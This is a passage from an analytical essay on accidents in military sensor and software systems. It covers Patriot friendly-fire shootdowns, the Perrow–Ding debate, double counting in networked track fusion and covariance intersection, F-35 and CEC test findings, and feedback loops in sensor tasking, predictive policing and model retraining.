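| IFF | A reply from the aircraft | Unexplained, though Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war as a whole | Defense Science Board |

Speed was the most promising check, since a ballistic missile is much faster than an F/A-18. The crew could display it by pressing a tab on the console, but they had only seconds before the predicted impact. Riggs's sources describe the launch differently from Central Command's account. They say that an officer at the command centre told the battery to ready its launchers, which was enough to set off an automatic launch. If so, nobody had to give a separate order to fire, and the crew had no later chance to check the speed.

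About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were farther from the front and had more time. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its display at once, and its commanders no longer trusted the system enough to fire. The control station therefore probably had the information needed to catch the error, but a crew could use it only if they had time to spare or a reason to doubt the symbol.

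Patriot crews had good reason to doubt the missile symbols on their screens. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, the crews would have seen as many false missiles as real ones. Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks, so most of the symbols were probably wrong. The Defense Science Board criticised a largely automatic operating procedure that suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

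Patriot performed well against missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine intercepts out of nine, and the Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success. This record makes it harder to judge how cautious the software should have been, because any rule that makes crews wait also gives a real missile more time to arrive.

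### Ding's objection

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that Perrow's theory overlooks the years before a weapon enters service. In *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, he blames what engineers call the waterfall model. The military writes the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. The software may be confusing to use, and developers may never learn how soldiers operate it in practice. Even when soldiers find a hazard, it may be too late to fix.

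Ding's clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure. In February 1991, a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown while the system ran continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that this accident was not "normal", because people understood the cause and already had a remedy.

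He makes a similar argument about the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience at the company that built Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so crews had to compare altitudes in their heads. His managers had reasonable objections, though, including limited screen space and doubts that the radar could measure the rate accurately enough.

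Ding's account of the 2003 shootdowns relies heavily on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has decades of experience with Patriot units. Hawley recalled testing an early Patriot interface that was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. After the shootdowns, the laboratory began a project on the vigilance of Patriot crews, but ended up warning against blaming them too much. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent shortcomings to decisions made years earlier by designers, software engineers and testers. They also traced them to trainers and unit commanders, so their explanation is broader than Ding's, which focuses on procurement.

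Ding's argument is strongest on the classification criteria. Had they worked with crews from the start, developers might have made it easy to adapt the criteria to a particular enemy's missiles. His argument is weaker on IFF. He attributes its poor performance to technology developed by Raytheon, but the Defense Science Board doesn't name the company and describes combat identification as a problem that goes beyond Patriot. In the Tornado shootdown, the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked and the fault was in the British aircraft.

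He also doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information. If Riggs's sources are right, the battery that held fire suggests otherwise.

By contrast, Ding describes flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. The case shows that quick repairs are possible when developers can reach users, but it is weak evidence about weapons. The overload was obvious as soon as the software struggled to load, whereas a wrong missile label may look normal until after the launch.

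### A reply from Perrow's side

A defender of Perrow can point out that a known fault doesn't rule out a system accident. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. Perrow's criterion is whether anyone had anticipated how the failures would combine, and some combinations appear only when many units operate together.

The Patriot test programme supports this reply. The Pentagon's test office states in its 2004 entry on *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* that only one simulator was available for Patriot's operational testing, so testers could examine only one battery at a time. If false tracks arise when two radars track the same aircraft, testing a single battery cannot produce them. In Kuwait, soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like the false tracks, and Raytheon's trainer there could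 not make the system reproduce them.

Ding could answer that testing one battery at a time was a procurement decision. The test office made a realistic recommendation to buy one or two more simulators and join exercises with many types of aircraft and sensors. But more testing has limits too. With 60 Patriot units there are 1,770 possible pairs, and the result for each pair depends on where the radars stand, how they time their pulses and where the aircraft fly. Most pairs would be too far apart to interfere, but a test range can still reproduce only a small part of the conditions of a war.

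Ding has the better argument about the Tornado. He quotes Scharre's finding that operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot also targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in an April 2002 exercise. People had therefore seen the dangerous result before, although nobody could have predicted the late shipment and the undetected power failure on one particular night.

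Ding concedes that false tracks from neighbouring radars fit Perrow's theory, because they were relatively unpredictable and hard to discover during development. By April 2003, however, the battery in Jordan had seen false tracks, and an officer in the Patriot battalion that shot White down had been sending daily reports about them to higher command. The battalion's commander had also demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative in person. Users could therefore reach the developer, but nobody could give them an answer in time. A closer working relationship might have produced a warning to every crew and pilot more easily than a repair, because a warning didn't require anyone to understand the cause.

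### The three questions applied to each shootdown

The Tornado's IFF set failed, while Patriot's classifier followed its criteria. Perrow also counts failures of supply and procedure, which would include the missing communications equipment and the unloaded codes. Several failures therefore combined, but the earlier test results and exercises make the shootdown a weak example of a system accident. The cross-checks failed because some received no data and the IFF check relied on the same missing reply that had helped produce the missile label. Automatically comparing the symbol with the published return routes might have raised doubt, since the Tornado was following the prescribed speed and height, but the planners had not considered the batteries' positions when they wrote those procedures.

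The public record does not show whether every component met its specification when White was shot down. According to Riggs, none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders were working. If Postol's explanation is right, each radar may have worked properly on its own, and the false tracks resulted from the kind of component interaction Leveson describes. If the software instead mislabelled a single clear track, the classifier may have been at fault.

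The warnings before this second shootdown were specific, but they didn't reach the people at risk. The Army acknowledged in its briefing that nobody had passed the experience in Jordan to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father told Riggs that the only warning his son's squadron received was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado. Cross-checks between batteries made matters worse, because two radars with the same weakness gave the command centre more confidence in the wrong answer. The measured speed could have contradicted both radars, but the display showed it only if the busy crew asked for it.

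## Networked sensors that count one observation twice

In April 2003, a second Patriot battery reported the same "missile" as the first, and the command centre took the agreement as confirmation. Those batteries had separate radars, but on a data network two matching reports can come from one observation by one radar. Station A shares a track, station B passes it back, and A's fusion software treats the returning track as a second observation that agrees with its own. A then shares the track again with a smaller stated error, and B does the same in return. Engineers call this double counting, although the same observation can be counted many more than two times.

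This is a feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues describe, and it is hidden if nobody at A knows that B relays A's tracks. It is also the fastest loop in a sensing chain, because a track can return over a data link within seconds, while a loop through training data can take weeks or months. The loop can occur even if no stage is learned, and the worked examples here require only the standard fusion rule.

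### How a 10-metre error becomes 2.2 metres

An estimate's information is the inverse of its error variance. The standard rule for combining estimates adds their information, which is correct as long as their errors are independent. Suppose a radar measures an aircraft's position along one line with a standard deviation of 10 metres (a variance of 100 square metres), and stations A and B each hold a copy of that measurement. If its information counts as one unit, each station starts with one. The stations then take turns sending each other their current estimates, and the receiver adds the incoming estimate's information to its own.

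| Exchange | Receiving station | Units held before | Units received | New total | Stated standard deviation (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | A | 5 | 8 | 13 | 2.8 |
| 6 | B | 8 | 13 | 21 | 2.2 |

Each total is the sum of the two before it. After six exchanges, B reports a variance of 100/21, or 4.8 square metres, although no radar has measured the aircraft again. The estimated position never changes, because both stations always hold the same one. If the radar was 15 metres off, both tracks are still 15 metres off, but B's variance now makes an error that large look almost impossible.

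The understated variance does harm when the next real measurement arrives. Suppose a second radar measures the position, also with a variance of 100, and the aircraft has barely moved. The tracker's correction factor K is the track's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With the correct track variance of 100, K is 0.5 and the new measurement gets half the weight. With the understated variance of 4.8, K is about 0.05, so the tracker almost ignores good new data.

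An understated variance can also split one aircraft into two tracks. Suppose a third station follows the aircraft with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and fusion matches two tracks only if the difference between them is within three standard deviations. With correct variances, the standard deviation of this difference is √(100 + 25), or 11.2 metres, so the limit is about 34 metres and two tracks of the same aircraft fail the test about once in 370 times. With B's stated variance, the limit shrinks to about 16 metres but the real errors stay the same, so the test fails about one time in seven and the network may show a second aircraft that doesn't exist.

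A real tracker adds uncertainty between updates because the aircraft may have turned. This keeps the variance from shrinking indefinitely, but the variance can still settle well below its true value.

Identity can go the same way. Suppose a classifier gives a 70 per cent chance that a contact is a missile, starting from even odds. The odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. If fusion treats three copies of this result as independent, it multiplies the odds together:

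2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of about 93 per cent. A weapon that requires 90 per cent confidence would now accept the label, based on a single classification with an estimated 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Contrary evidence would also have too little effect. If another station independently estimates the chance of a missile at only 30 per cent, the two results should cancel out and leave a probability of 50 per cent. The combined probability is instead 84 per cent, because the first result has been counted three times.

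A false identity may be harder to correct than a false position, because a radar measures position again on every scan, while an identity can rest on a single event, like the brief IFF reply that started the F-14 report on the Vincennes. People can also double-count what they hear, since three people repeating one console reading sound much like three separate readings.

### Fusing tracks without knowing their history

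The engineers Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised a rule for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. They called it covariance intersection. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, it gives

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂)

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. (For positions in two or three dimensions, P₁ and P₂ become covariance matrices, and matrix inverses replace the divisions.) The standard rule adds the two amounts of information in full, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them.

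If both inputs are copies with a variance of 100, then

1/P = ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100 = 1/100

so P is 100 whatever the weight. Stations A and B could pass their tracks back and forth all day and still state a standard deviation of 10 metres. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through the same case with two variances of 1 and remarks that the rule "correctly refuses to claim a precision gain" when the correlation is unknown.

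Covariance intersection is safe because it allows for the worst case. If two estimates both have a variance of 100 and fusion averages them equally, the true variance of the average is 50 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That variance is 50 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 100 if the estimates are copies (ρ = 1). Covariance intersection always gives a variance of 100, so it never understates the error. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) describes this property as provable consistency.

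Covariance intersection understates precision when the inputs are independent. Combining two equally good radars should then give a standard deviation of 7.1 metres, and combining four should give 5, but covariance intersection gives 10 in both cases, the same as a single radar. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated and cannot use whatever independent information they contain.

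The loss is smaller when sensors complement each other. Suppose one station has a standard deviation of 5 metres north to south and 20 metres east to west, and a second station, off to the side, has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of about 6.9 metres in both directions. The standard rule would give 4.9 metres if the errors were independent, but 6.9 in both directions is far more useful than the 5 and 20 from either station alone.

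Engineers can avoid some of the loss of precision by using covariance intersection only for tracks that arrive over the network. A station can combine its own new radar measurements using the standard rule, because they haven't passed through any other station. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) describes a group of drones that each run their own tracker and apply covariance intersection to the positions they exchange. Besides relaying information, the drones may start from the same prior estimate, observe the same things, or assume the same model of how a target moves, and the paper gives all of these as reasons for caution. If the drones share a motion model, a sudden turn can throw off several trackers in the same direction even if they have never exchanged a message.

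Researchers have looked for less wasteful methods. The 2016 game-theoretic method also allows for correlation and did better than covariance intersection in its simulations. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as a mature subject and fusion with partial knowledge as still an active research area. Stations on a military network usually have partial knowledge. For example, a station may know that B sometimes relays its tracks but not which ones.

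Covariance intersection also requires inputs whose stated variances aren't too low. Suppose one old station on the network still uses the standard rule and has lowered its stated variance to 4.8 by counting the same observation repeatedly. In one dimension, a newer station that chooses ω to minimize its own stated variance will discard its own sound estimate and adopt the old station's, whose variance is understated. Upgrading most of the stations therefore doesn't protect the network from errors in the rest.

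For identity, the equivalent method averages log-odds instead of adding them. Three copies of a 70 per cent classification then stay at 70 per cent, but so do two independent 70 per cent classifications, which should combine to give about 84 per cent.

### Source tags and reporting responsibility

A station that knows where a track came from doesn't have to assume the worst. A source tag lists the measurements or stations that contributed to a track. Suppose A holds measurement 1, and B holds measurement 1 and a new measurement 2, each worth one unit. When B's track arrives, A reads the tag, sees that both tracks contain measurement 1, and subtracts it once:

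1 + 2 − 1 = 2

A now has two units from two measurements. Without the tag it would have claimed three.

A complete tag lists every measurement used in a track, and these lists get long. Two radars that each look every four seconds make 300 measurements of an aircraft in ten minutes, and a link that carries hundreds of tracks has little room for such lists. A shorter tag might name only the stations. If B's track then carries A's name, A can discard the track and lose measurement 2, or accept it and count measurement 1 twice. Tags can also disappear when a ship forwards tracks between links, because it must translate them from one network's format to another's. The receiving stations may then treat the relay as the source.

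*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, stations send only innovations instead of complete estimates. An innovation is the difference between a new measurement and what the tracker predicted, together with its uncertainty. It contains mostly new information, so innovations from different stations are closer to independent than their complete estimates are.

Military data links take a simpler approach called reporting responsibility, in which only one station reports each track, normally the one with the best data. If B doesn't report an aircraft that A is already reporting, B can't return A's own track to it. But the rule works only if the stations correctly match their tracks of the same object. When they don't, both report it and the network shows two aircraft. The rule also prevents other stations from receiving B's independent evidence, including evidence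 of an error in A's track.

Handing over reporting responsibility can reintroduce the feedback loop. Suppose A reports a track based on one measurement, and B privately adds a measurement of its own. When responsibility passes to B, it reports the combined track, and A adds both measurements to the one it already has. Two measurements have now been counted as three. If the station with the smallest stated error is chosen to report, the job goes to the one that has double-counted most, because double-counting shrinks the stated error.

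Learned fusion makes sources harder to trace. Under the standard rule, information from different sources adds up, so a station can subtract its earlier contribution. In a neural network, the influence of one radar report depends on all the other inputs and on what the network learned in training, so there is no fixed amount to subtract. A tag can still list every source, but if every track lists the same five stations, station A can't tell whether its own report supplied nearly all of the answer or hardly any. Some networks also carry an internal memory from one update to the next, so an old report may keep affecting the output after it has dropped off the list.

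Training can also conceal the loop. Suppose engineers train the fusion stage on recordings from two stations that already exchange tracks. The fusion stage may learn that a stated error of 2 metres usually means 10, and correct for that. If the military then adds a third station or doubles the message rate, the stated errors shrink further and the learned correction is wrong. Engineers can remove one source from a recording, rerun the fusion stage and see how much the result changes, but this measures the source's influence only in the recorded situation.

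### Duplicate and false tracks in the F-35

The F-35 fighter fuses data from its radar, infrared cameras and other sensors, and shares tracks with other F-35s over a dedicated data link. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), criticised faults in this fusion for several years. No public account attributes the faults to double counting or mentions learned components, and the makers have not published enough to settle whether either was involved.

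In his annual report for 2014, the office's director, Michael Gilmore, called fusion deficient both for the aircraft's own sensors and for data from outside. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes him as adding that the Distributed Aperture System, a set of infrared cameras around the aircraft, kept producing false target tracks even with later software. In April 2016, Gilmore (2016) told the Senate that, to try to meet an unrealistic schedule, the programme had released to operational units a new software version that inherited fusion problems from the previous one.

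Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017) cites Gilmore's findings that the F-35 sometimes displayed several false tracks when only one enemy radar was transmitting. F-35s then shared erroneous tracks over the data link, so one aircraft's mistake could reach the whole formation. This is the closest example to a feedback loop in the F-35 record. Double counting would also require a second aircraft to send the false track back and the first to accept it as new evidence, but the article describes neither step.

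*F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes almost the opposite of mistaking one observation for two. When the radar and the targeting camera detected the same target, the computer failed to combine their observations and displayed two targets. Some pilots dealt with the extra targets by switching sensors off. DOT&E rightly called this "unacceptable for combat", because it cleans up the display by discarding independent evidence.

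It's hard to tell how far the problem persists. DOT&E completed its main operational test report in February 2024, but it is classified. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* describes the version POGO obtained under the Freedom of Information Act as heavily redacted. In the public copy of an annex on newer software, DOT&E (2024) says later versions often disturbed functions that earlier ones had delivered, but most of the text on how well the aircraft performed is missing.

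The latest public account is DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter in its annual report of March 2026. The chapter doesn't mention fusion errors or false tracks, but that doesn't show they have been fixed. DOT&E could not judge the combat effectiveness of 30R08, the newest software for most of the fleet, because there had been too little testing. Developers had planned three iterations of this software but needed at least thirteen. In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about it, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned capabilities that had worked before.

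According to the same chapter, pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, the maintenance software does not log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them. If a reset also clears a false track, investigators may have little to study.

### The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) links ships and radar aircraft so that one unit can fire at a target using another's data. According to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, units exchange sensor measurements, including radar and IFF data, and a processor on each unit fuses them with its own to build tracks. This design should avoid the simplest form of double counting, because a measurement with a recorded time and origin is easy to recognise if it arrives twice. Repeated data is harder to spot in a finished track,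 which has already blended its sources. Units on the network also use ordinary data links that carry finished tracks, so data could in principle leave through one network, return through another and be counted again.

Between September 2012 and mid-2013, the Navy tested a new version of CEC for the E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft. DOT&E concluded in September 2013 that the new version was "not operationally effective" and worse than the one it replaced. One deficiency was the number of dual tracks (several tracks for a single object), which was "well in excess of historical results". The public summary does not give a cause.

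It does list three other faults involving interactions between parts. Errors in aligning one unit's sensors with another's seriously reduced CEC's ability to keep the same tracks on every unit. Mismatches between CEC and the aircraft's mission computer degraded the air picture that other ships and aircraft received. CEC also interfered electrically with the aircraft's radar altimeter, which became unreliable at certain heights. The testers recommended changing the interface so that CEC could use the E-2D's radar data without waiting for the mission computer to create a track.

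Misalignment alone can produce dual tracks. If one radar's bearing is off by a fifth of a degree, an aircraft 100 kilometres away appears about 350 metres to the side of its true position. A correctly aligned radar shows the aircraft in the right place, and fusion may then produce two tracks for the one aircraft. But DOT&E listed the alignment errors and the dual tracks separately and did not say that one caused the other. Double counting is another possible cause, but there is no public evidence for it.

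The Navy tested the E-2D version again in June 2019, but DOT&E judged the test inadequate. The Navy did not complete four planned events, failed to collect CEC data on board the aircraft in two others, flew targets at the wrong heights and used the wrong IFF mode. The results suggested that some of the earlier deficiencies "may have been corrected" but did not show which ones. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the Navy had not acted on DOT&E's recommendation to test this version further.

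Testing of the ship versions has also been slow. In December 2023, equipment on a supporting unit broke down during a test with a Zumwalt-class destroyer, so testers couldn't evaluate how CEC distributes data, one of their main aims. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Navy tested CEC on the cruiser Chosin with a destroyer in March 2025, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard the cruiser cut the test short. DOT&E still has too little data to judge the current versions on cruisers, destroyers or the newest carriers. The Navy now expects to finish this testing in fiscal year 2028, 23 years after CEC reached full operational capability. The report does not mention dual tracks. Ships with CEC have meanwhile gone into combat, including the cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

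The Navy could test for duplicate tracks without sending a fleet to sea. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes laboratories across the United States that fed one scripted air battle to several combat systems at once. The radar signals and data links were simulated, but the combat systems were the same as those on ships. Analysts then checked whether the systems maintained a common air picture. Because they had written the script, they knew how many aircraft there were and could not mistake an extra track for an extra aircraft. The laboratories could also test software still in development, when it was relatively cheap to fix. However, Foster and colleagues found that because the laboratories and the committee that certified the systems communicated poorly, some tests never took place and some analyses didn't meet the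 committee's needs.

### The three questions applied to double counting

In the two-station example, every component meets its specification. Each station applies the fusion rule correctly, and a tester who gives one station independent inputs will find its stated errors accurate. The rule's assumption of independence becomes false only when someone connects the stations, so a resulting accident would be a component interaction of the kind Leveson describes. The E-2D version of CEC, by contrast, fell short in its operational test. No cause has been published, so nobody outside the programme can say whether its dual tracks came from a faulty component or from the interaction of several sound ones.

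Julier and Uhlmann published covariance intersection, their remedy for double counting, in the 1990s, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats the problem as ordinary textbook material. If two stations with a documented link still double-counted an observation, it would be hard to call the resulting accident a system accident in Perrow's sense, because the problem was foreseeable. A loop through an undeclared relay would be less foreseeable, but covariance intersection would protect against that as well, since it doesn't require anyone to know the path.

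Comparing the stations with each other can't reveal the error, because both hold exactly the same position. Comparing a track's calculated error with its actual error works better. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends two statistics for this. Each divides a squared error by the variance the tracker calculated for it, so in one dimension the average should be about 1. The first uses the true position. In the example it would average 21 after six exchanges, which is easy to detect, but the true position is known only in simulations and on instrumented test ranges. The second uses the gap between the track and the next measurement, which is available in combat. It would average only 1.9, because the new radar's own error, which the tracker accounts for correctly, makes up most of the expected gap. Software would need a run of measurements to distinguish that from chance, and even then it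 couldn't identify the cause, since an overlooked timing error or a poor noise model can produce the same result.

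## Sensors and training data steered by earlier detections

A chain's output can feed back into it through its own sensors as well as over a data link. A detection in one place sends the radar, camera or drone back for another look, which produces more detections there. Months later, engineers may retrain the detector on recordings chosen because of those detections. The record can be badly skewed because nobody looked elsewhere, even though nothing was counted twice and every entry may be genuine.

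Much of the public research on this loop concerns police patrols, and the policing software in these studies learns from data. In a weapon, hand-written rules can also steer the sensors, but the slower loop through retraining exists only if at least one stage of the pipeline is trained on data.

### Steering a sensor and retraining a detector

Sensor tasking is the choice of where a sensor looks next. Software makes this choice many times a second for a radar with an electronically steered beam, while headquarters staff planning drone flights make it every few hours. High-ranking tracks get more radar time, which makes them more precise, while lower-ranked tracks get fewer looks and may lapse. Designers mostly want this, since a radar can't watch everything equally well.

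The trouble starts when the chain treats an unwatched area as an empty one. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a launcher is hidden in a wood, and a drone searching the wood would spot a launcher four times in five. If the drone searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.079

If the drone never goes there, the chance is still 30 per cent. A database that stores only detections has no entry for the place in either case, and a planner who reads it may send the next drone elsewhere.

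Retraining takes weeks or longer, because people have to collect recordings, label them and test a new version. A tasking error ends when somebody points the sensor elsewhere, but a training error stays in the detector and spreads to every unit that installs the new version. Tasking also affects training, because a sensor records only what it is pointed at, so most of the selection happens before anyone chooses clips to label.

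### Two sectors with the same traffic

In this invented example, two vehicles an hour cross each of two sectors, one in the north and one in the south. A single drone flies ten hours a day, watches one sector at a time and spots every vehicle in it. On the first day, the crew happens to spend six hours in the north, where it records 12 vehicles, and four in the south, where it records 8. After that, planners either divide each day's hours in proportion to the vehicles recorded so far in each sector, or send the drone all day to the sector with the higher total.

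| End of day | Hours in proportion: north, south | Northern share | All hours to the leader: north, south | Northern share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 8 | 60% | 12, 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 24, 16 | 60% | 32, 8 | 80% |
| 3 | 36, 24 | 60% | 52, 8 | 87% |
| 6 | 72, 48 | 60% | 112, 8 | 93% |

The proportional rule preserves the first day's chance difference between north and south indefinitely, even though the rule looks fair. Under the other rule the difference grows, and after six days the north appears to have fourteen times as much traffic as the south.

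Dividing each count by the hours of observation corrects this. The north has 112 vehicles in 56 hours and the south has 8 in 4 hours, so both average two an hour. But the southern figure is five days old, and if the enemy has since moved south, no calculation from the existing record can reveal it.

Retraining the detector on this record can also make the correction fail. Suppose the south is wooded. With only eight southern examples, the retrained detector might find 90 per cent of the vehicles in the north and 60 per cent in the south. An hour of watching would then yield an average of 1.8 detections in the north and 1.2 in the south, so the south would look quieter even after the correction. Counting hours adjusts for the time the drone spent over each sector, but not for the vehicles the detector missed.

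### The urn model of predictive policing

Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied this loop in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They imagined a police force with one officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the force draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other neighbourhood add no balls, because no officer is there to discover them.

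Suppose the officer is equally likely to discover a crime in either place. The probability that the next ball added is an A ball then equals A's current share of the urn, so nothing pulls the share back towards half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

If the rates differ, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets almost every patrol, even if its rate is only slightly higher, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour reaches 90 per cent A after about 900 balls if A's rate is twice B's, and after nearly six million if the rates are 6 to 5. A small difference in crime is therefore unlikely to produce a complete runaway in practice, and the skew in the starting record would matter far more.

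Their correction uses a second draw. When the officer discovers a crime, the force draws another ball and adds a new one only if this second ball has the other colour. If p is A's share of the urn, and a and b are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to A or B, the daily chances of adding a ball are

A: p × a × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × b × p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both and cancels, so the urn gains balls in the ratio a to b, regardless of how the patrols were divided. A discovery in a heavily patrolled place counts for less because it was more likely to happen. In simulations with crime data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn drifted towards one district, while the corrected one converged on the true proportions. The correction changes only the records that go into the software, so a city could apply it to a product whose code it can't inspect.

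Crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer is, weaken the runaway feedback but don't remove it without such a correction. These reports are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations of Bogotá in which districts where fewer victims went to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

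Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records. They compared PredPol, a predictive-policing program, with hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes were densest. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers had a 75 per cent chance. The next day's patrols depended on the crimes officers had detected and, in some runs, on those residents had reported. In the example they mapped, both methods left patrols more concentrated on the last day than on the first. PredPol detected a larger share of crimes on average than hot-spot policing in seven of the eight settings, but its bias grew faster.

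A fairly simple density map was therefore enough to create the loop, and the more sophisticated model sped it up. Sometimes the bias led to more patrols in White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier research on Oakland. A loop exaggerates differences already in the record, so the direction of the bias depends on the city.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues that ran PredPol on invented crimes scattered at random. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. The simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions, so the limited number of patrols may have caused some of the concentration.

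In a randomised trial by Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues, the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. This is evidence against the loop, but it doesn't settle whether the loop exists, because the trial did not measure how patrols concentrate after long use.

### When the error grows and when it dies out

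Anton Khritankov has studied the same problem in systems whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) uses a simulated system for predicting house prices. Buyers and sellers see the predicted price and agree on something close to it, and the sale becomes training data. *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (Khritankov, 2023) derives conditions under which such loops arise and examines how to measure them.

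The most general treatment is by Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*. They follow the distribution of the model's errors from one step to the next. In the simplest case, if f₀ is the distribution at the start, the distribution at step t is

fₜ(x) = ψₜ × f₀(ψₜ × x)

where ψₜ is a number that squeezes or stretches the errors. An initial spread of 10 metres becomes 2 metres if ψ is 5, and 20 metres if ψ is one half. If ψ keeps growing, the errors shrink towards zero, and if ψ falls towards zero, they spread without limit.

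They tested this with linear models on 2,000 synthetic data points. At each step they replaced one training value with either a genuine new value or the model's prediction plus noise. They varied the share of values that came from predictions (p) and the variance of the noise, expressed as a multiple (s) of the model's current error.

A rough calculation, which ignores changes in the model itself, accounts for their results. If v₀ is the error variance in genuine data and v is the current one, then after a complete turnover of the training data

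new v = (1 − p) × v₀ + p × s × v

| Share from predictions (p) | Noise multiple (s) | Rough calculation | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | Falls to zero | Error shrinks towards zero |
| One in ten | 0.9 | Settles at 0.99 of v₀ | Error stays almost the same |
| All | 3 | Triples with each turnover | Error keeps spreading |

Under this approximation, the error grows without limit when p × s is greater than 1. The first row looks like success but may be the most dangerous, because the model's error is zero only against data the model produced. If it values every house 10 per cent too high and every buyer pays the suggested price, the sale records will match its valuations. Malik and Manzoor similarly find in *The Economics of Machine Learning Feedback Loops* that pricing algorithms in such a loop become overconfident.

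Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He supposes that each recorded outcome depends partly on the truth and partly on the model's previous prediction. Retraining then gives

new prediction = (α × truth + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

where α and β are the strengths of the two influences and δ is a penalty that engineers can add to pull predictions towards zero. The initial error dies out if β, ignoring its sign, is smaller than 1 + δ. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the predictions settle on the truth, even though nine-tenths of each outcome came from the model. It takes a while, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 rounds a tenth of the error is left, which is almost two years if engineers retrain every month.

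If β is 1.1, the error grows by a tenth each round. A penalty of 0.5 stops the growth, but the predictions then settle at 0.1 / (1.5 − 1.1), or a quarter of the true value. Hardt acknowledges that this preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. The ranking may be enough for a video site, but a weapon that fires above a fixed confidence also needs the absolute numbers to be right.

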